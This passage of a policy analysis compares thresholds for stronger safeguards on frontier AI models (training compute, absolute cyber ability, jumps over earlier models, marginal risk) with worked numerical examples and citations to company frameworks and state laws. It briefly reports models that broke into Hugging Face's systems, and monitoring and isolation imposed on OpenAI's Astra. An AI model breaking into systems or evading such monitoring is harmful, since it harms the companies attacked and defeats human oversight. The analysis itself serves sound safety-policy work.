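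Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would improve either arrangement. Outsiders can already test public models, as SecureBio does by asking them hundreds of questions every few weeks. They can't easily check the company's decisions about access, because they don't see who applied, whom it turned away or why.

### Does trading need a tier?

Neither company's access programme covers trading, and Fable's classifiers didn't screen for it. IMC, a trading firm that tried Fable 5 before release, reported that the model did very well on nearly all of the firm's trading analysis tests. The comment is weak evidence of a trading advantage because it appeared in Anthropic's product announcement, but it does show that a firm that might profit from the model could simply buy it.

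That seems right, since forecasting better than other traders isn't misuse, and an access tier would only give the approved firms an advantage. Theft from smart contracts is a form of hacking, so the cyber safeguards already apply to it.

Early access can give an unfair lead to a firm that trades, even if the developer granted the access for other reasons. The developer could address this by releasing the model to all traders at once, or by forbidding early testers to trade on its output.

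Anthropic's move from restricting a whole model to restricting certain abilities also reduces the commercial advantage of being in the programme. When a bank had Mythos Preview for security work, its competitors couldn't buy that model for any purpose. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which competitors can buy, so the bank's trading desk gains little from the bank's place in the programme.

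## Can marginal gains serve as thresholds for stronger safeguards?

Companies and lawmakers usually decide whether a model needs restricted access by setting a threshold, a level at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The threshold can be based on the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do, how much it improves on the developer's previous model, or how much risk it adds beyond what people can already use. Any threshold is partly arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research group, compares this to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66, but still considers thresholds necessary. The choice of measure matters because different thresholds can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

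Suppose a new model solves 45 per cent of a hard exploit-building test. The developer's previous model solved 3 per cent, and the best rival model already available solves 40 per cent.

| Rule | This model | Does the rule trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Training took at least 10^25 calculations | Unknown | Depends on how the developer trained it |
| Score of at least 30% | 45% | Yes |
| At least 20 points better than the developer's previous model | 42 points better | Yes |
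| At least 10 points better than the best available rival | 5 points better | No |

The numbers are invented, but companies and governments already use some version of each rule.

### Training computation

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took at least 10^25 calculations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists those duties as testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents and keeping it secure. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23.

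California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that every developer above the threshold has to publish a report on its model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework. New York has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds.

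A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before starting it, so a computation rule can apply earlier than any test of ability, and it is also hard to dispute. But it covers large models whether or not they are dangerous. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three date from 2025, and none led the security tests described earlier. Newer models may also be above that threshold, since developers often don't publish their figures.

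The rule misses dangerous models that take little compute to train, such as small specialised ones. It also misses more models as training methods improve. If methods get 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years and 4.6 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. When California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

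The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as risky and apply the heaviest duties to it. New York's legislators considered a rule for distilled models but dropped it from the final text. CSIS notes that the rule would not have covered small, powerful models made in other ways.

California lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Yet they removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, but a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs.

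### An absolute level of ability

Most large developers also set thresholds for what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can build working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. It counts as Critical if it can do either of the following:

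- find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when a person gives it only a general goal

Astra was the first model to reach Critical. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out, and it acted without waiting for certainty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of all work in which Astra used tools, and the strictest isolation for the computers involved. This kind of monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covered. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, though the break-in at Hugging Face was another reason for the pause.

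By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the definition. In one test on known flaws, the model had found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

A rule like this covers a dangerous model regardless of its size or what rivals have released. But it doesn't distinguish between models within a level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February and still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in the summer, after months of rapid progress. The definitions also depend on vague words such as "many" and "hardened". The models that broke into Hugging Face had used a previously unknown flaw and moved through a real company's systems, yet OpenAI had not designated any of them Critical.

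Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI systems that have enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage
- automating or greatly accelerating research, above all on AI itself

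Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities, as described in the last section, without a formal threshold that requires it to. This leaves the company free to act early, but outsiders can't predict when it will impose or lift restrictions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version METR reviewed in December 2025, they covered cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, among other risks. A model reaches the first level for these weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

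Several of these absolute thresholds measure uplift against a baseline fixed at some date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in biology with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. For help with new weapons, Anthropic's baseline includes, for example, the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines don't change, a rival can't weaken the thresholds by releasing a better model.

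### A jump over the previous model

A large improvement is a warning even if nobody yet knows how dangerous the new model is. In the invented case, the new model solves 45 per cent of the test, but the developer's filters and staff have dealt only with one that solved 3 per cent. This is true even if a rival already has an equally capable model.

Anthropic's rules require it to publish a new risk analysis, without waiting for its next regular report, when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This requirement applies to chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment and automated research. It calls only for an analysis, not stronger safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't define "significantly".

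An older version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, was more precise. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. This made it clear when to test, but a fourfold increase in effective compute might double one skill and leave another unchanged.

After its models' score on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, OpenAI began to plan as though each new model might reach its High capability level. The increase was a good reason to prepare, even though it didn't prove that any model was dangerous.

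Faster progress across a series of models can also serve as a threshold. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the usual pace, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 on its own probably had not met it.

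Rules triggered by a jump in capability miss gradual progress. They also can't apply to a company's first model, and a company can avoid them by releasing many small updates. This can happen under Anthropic's wording even though it compares each model with those the company has already analysed. An analysis in an ordinary system card counts, so every release can reset the comparison.

### Marginal risk over everything available

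Safeguards slow honest users down and restrict their access, and they achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore argued that people who assess open-weight models should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already pose. It found that much of the research at the time hadn't done this.

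NIST, the American standards institute, takes a similar approach in its guidance on misuse. CSIS describes the central question as how much risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has. California's law applies the same idea narrowly by excluding risks from information that a public source already offers in much the same form. Meta's policy, as METR described it in 2025, bases its highest threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

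The result depends on what counts as available. Suppose an attacker has time for three independent attempts at an exploit, and the test scores are the chances of success.

| Best model the attacker can already use | Chance of at least one success with it | With the new 45% model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival that scores 40% | 78% | 83% | 5 points |
| An open-weight model that scores 15% | 39% | 83% | 45 points |

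If the rival's developer gives its best model only to vetted customers, most attackers are in the lower row. A rule that compares the new model with the best rival would then miss nearly all the added danger. A test of marginal risk should therefore count only the help attackers can get, including through jailbreaks and stolen accounts.

### The moving baseline

Even with a fair comparison, judging models by marginal risk can exempt one developer after another from stronger safeguards. Suppose the best publicly available model scores 40 per cent, and different companies then publish five models in turn, each scoring 5 points higher than the last. The final column shows the chance of building three different exploits in a row, which an attacker might need to do to get through several layers of defence.

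| Release | Score | Lead over the best available model | Gain since the start | Chance of three exploits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | – | – | 6% |
| 1 | 45% | 5 points | 5 points | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 5 points | 10 points | 13% |
| 3 | 55% | 5 points | 15 points | 17% |
| 4 | 60% | 5 points | 20 points | 22% |
| 5 | 65% | 5 points | 25 points | 27% |

A rule that requires a 10-point lead over rivals never triggers, even though the score has risen by 25 points and the chance of three successes has more than quadrupled. The 20-point jump rule may not trigger either, because if two companies take turns releasing models, each improves on its own previous model by only 10 points.

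Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but the total increase may still be unacceptable. The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. A company may release a model because it expects its competitor to release one, while the competitor reasons the same way.

Open-weight releases make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Doing so permanently raises the baseline for everyone else, so the least careful developer has the most influence over the standard.

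Freezing the baseline would fix much of this. If every model has to stay within 10 points of the original 40 per cent, the rule triggers at the second release. The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, instead lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough. Because the comparison is with a safe model rather than whatever is on the market, one reckless release doesn't lower the standard.

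### When rivals release comparable models

Some developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says such a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective, presumably than the other developer's.

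These conditions prevent a company from simply copying the least careful developer. But they apply to one change at a time, so, like the 10-point rule, they could miss five changes that are each too small to matter but have a large combined effect.

Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. An assessment by the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfil. In GovAI's view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

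The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic decides that the industry's overall risk is high but proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish a comparison with competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company both have to approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. These protections are procedural and don't set a limit on the risk.

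Comparisons with competitors can also make safeguards stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it promises to match or exceed them. But "highly capable" means that a model has passed the threshold for automated research, so a large lead in building exploits wouldn't by itself trigger the delay. Anthropic also expects to often know too little about its competitors to tell whether these promises apply.

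### Distance to harm

None of these rules shows whether a particular person could cause a particular harm. CSIS tries to measure this directly with its ladder of skills and resources. The gate at the top of the ladder is the point where a specified harm becomes feasible for that person. A higher gate means the harm is harder to cause, but not necessarily worse.

An evaluator using this approach has to specify the harm, the attacker and the obstacle the model removes. They then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or necessary expertise, list the obstacles that remain, and check whether defenders gain too. A threshold could then be whether the model would enable a criminal group with $50,000 and no exploit specialist to break into a fully updated company network within a month, which is much more informative than a score of 30 per cent on a test.

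Results in biology show why the steps after planning matter. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus. That result might well meet a threshold based on written plans, yet the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether participants completed the laboratory work.

In August 2026, by contrast, researchers used models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The models' ability mattered because the team already had the laboratory, the expertise and the means to make the DNA. The need for physical resources is even clearer with nuclear weapons, since a model that gets a perfect score on a physics exam still doesn't provide enriched uranium.

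This approach is probably the best way to choose an absolute threshold, but it needs expensive tests and much judgement about potential attackers. The baseline also still moves. Once an attacker has a rival developer's model, the next model seems to add little because the attacker already has that help. Evaluators therefore need to report both the distance that remains and how far all AI models together have reduced it since a fixed date.

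### Why the tests may mislead

A model's abilities within one domain can be very uneven. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits for new flaws, but about the same at avoiding detection. Averaging the scores could hide the dangerous skill, but a rule that triggers on any single test will produce false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent.

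Small leads are also hard to measure. If two models with true success rates of 45 and 40 per cent each attempt 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The 5-point lead would measure as 10 points or more about a quarter of the time, so chance would often decide whether a 10-point rule triggered. Using the same tasks for both models may reduce this error. The jump from 3 to 45 per cent would be obvious because it is at least six times any plausible error. Comparisons with rivals are harder still because a developer may be unable to test a competitor's restricted model without its safeguards.

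Models also reach the maximum score on some tests, as Astra did on ExploitBench. If a rival already scores 95 per cent, no model can lead it by 10 points, however much more capable it is. A small token budget can keep a dangerous model's score below an absolute threshold.

A model can also cross a threshold after its release. Suppose somebody builds a better scaffold that raises a model's score from 28 to 35 per cent. The training computation hasn't changed, and the developer hasn't released anything that would prompt a new test. The developer can retest and add safeguards if the model is closed, but not if it is open-weight.

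Safeguards that require proof of harm would usually come too late, because the best evidence is often the last to arrive. An exploit test takes days, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks, and the models were well out of date by the time its results appeared. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra, and it could safely take that time only because it had already added protections.

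### Combining ability and sudden gains

A better rule would base safeguards on a model's absolute ability and use sudden gains to trigger earlier testing. Suppose a developer tests its models regularly during training and before every release. If a model scores at least 10 points more than the last one fully assessed, the developer has to start another full assessment immediately, with temporary protections in place. If the model scores 30 per cent or more, it needs the strong safeguards whatever its rivals have done.

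| Last fully assessed model | New model | Early assessment? | Strong safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 15% | Yes | Only if the assessment finds another danger |
| 27% | 31% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 65% | No | Yes, they stay in place |

In the first row, which is the original case, a developer that notices the rise when the model reaches 13 per cent in training can start work on safeguards before it reaches 30. In the third row, an increase of only 4 points takes the model over the threshold, so watching for jumps can't replace routine testing. The baseline for comparison should change only after a full assessment, so that small updates add up and eventually trigger one.

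This rule uses marginal gains to detect large jumps, which tests can measure well, and a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. The decision to protect the public doesn't depend on a noisy 5-point difference. The 10- and 30-point figures would still need a better justification than being round numbers, and CSIS's approach could provide one.

Marginal risk would still be useful for deciding when to relax a safeguard. If anyone can download a model that scores 45 per cent, refusing exploit work from an equally good closed model inconveniences defenders and protects few people. That justifies relaxing one restriction on one ability, but not exempting the next model. An outside body should make the decision, and it should count only models that attackers can use in practice. The absolute threshold may also need to rise if defences improve, or fall if attackers learn to do more with the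 same model.

Parts of this system already exist. The EU's computing threshold determines which developers have the heaviest duties, and its code of practice calls for them to define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the code and California's law. But each company still chooses its own levels, so two companies could treat the same ability differently.

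Thresholds based on marginal gains mainly lack institutions to set and apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law for specifying how to override state laws in much more detail than how to define thresholds, measure abilities or choose assessors. Illinois requires outside evaluations of frontier models, while California and New York leave them optional.

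In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He would also limit the speed of AI development, so a sudden gain, otherwise a reason to test, could become a reason to slow down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause was voluntary and doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors.
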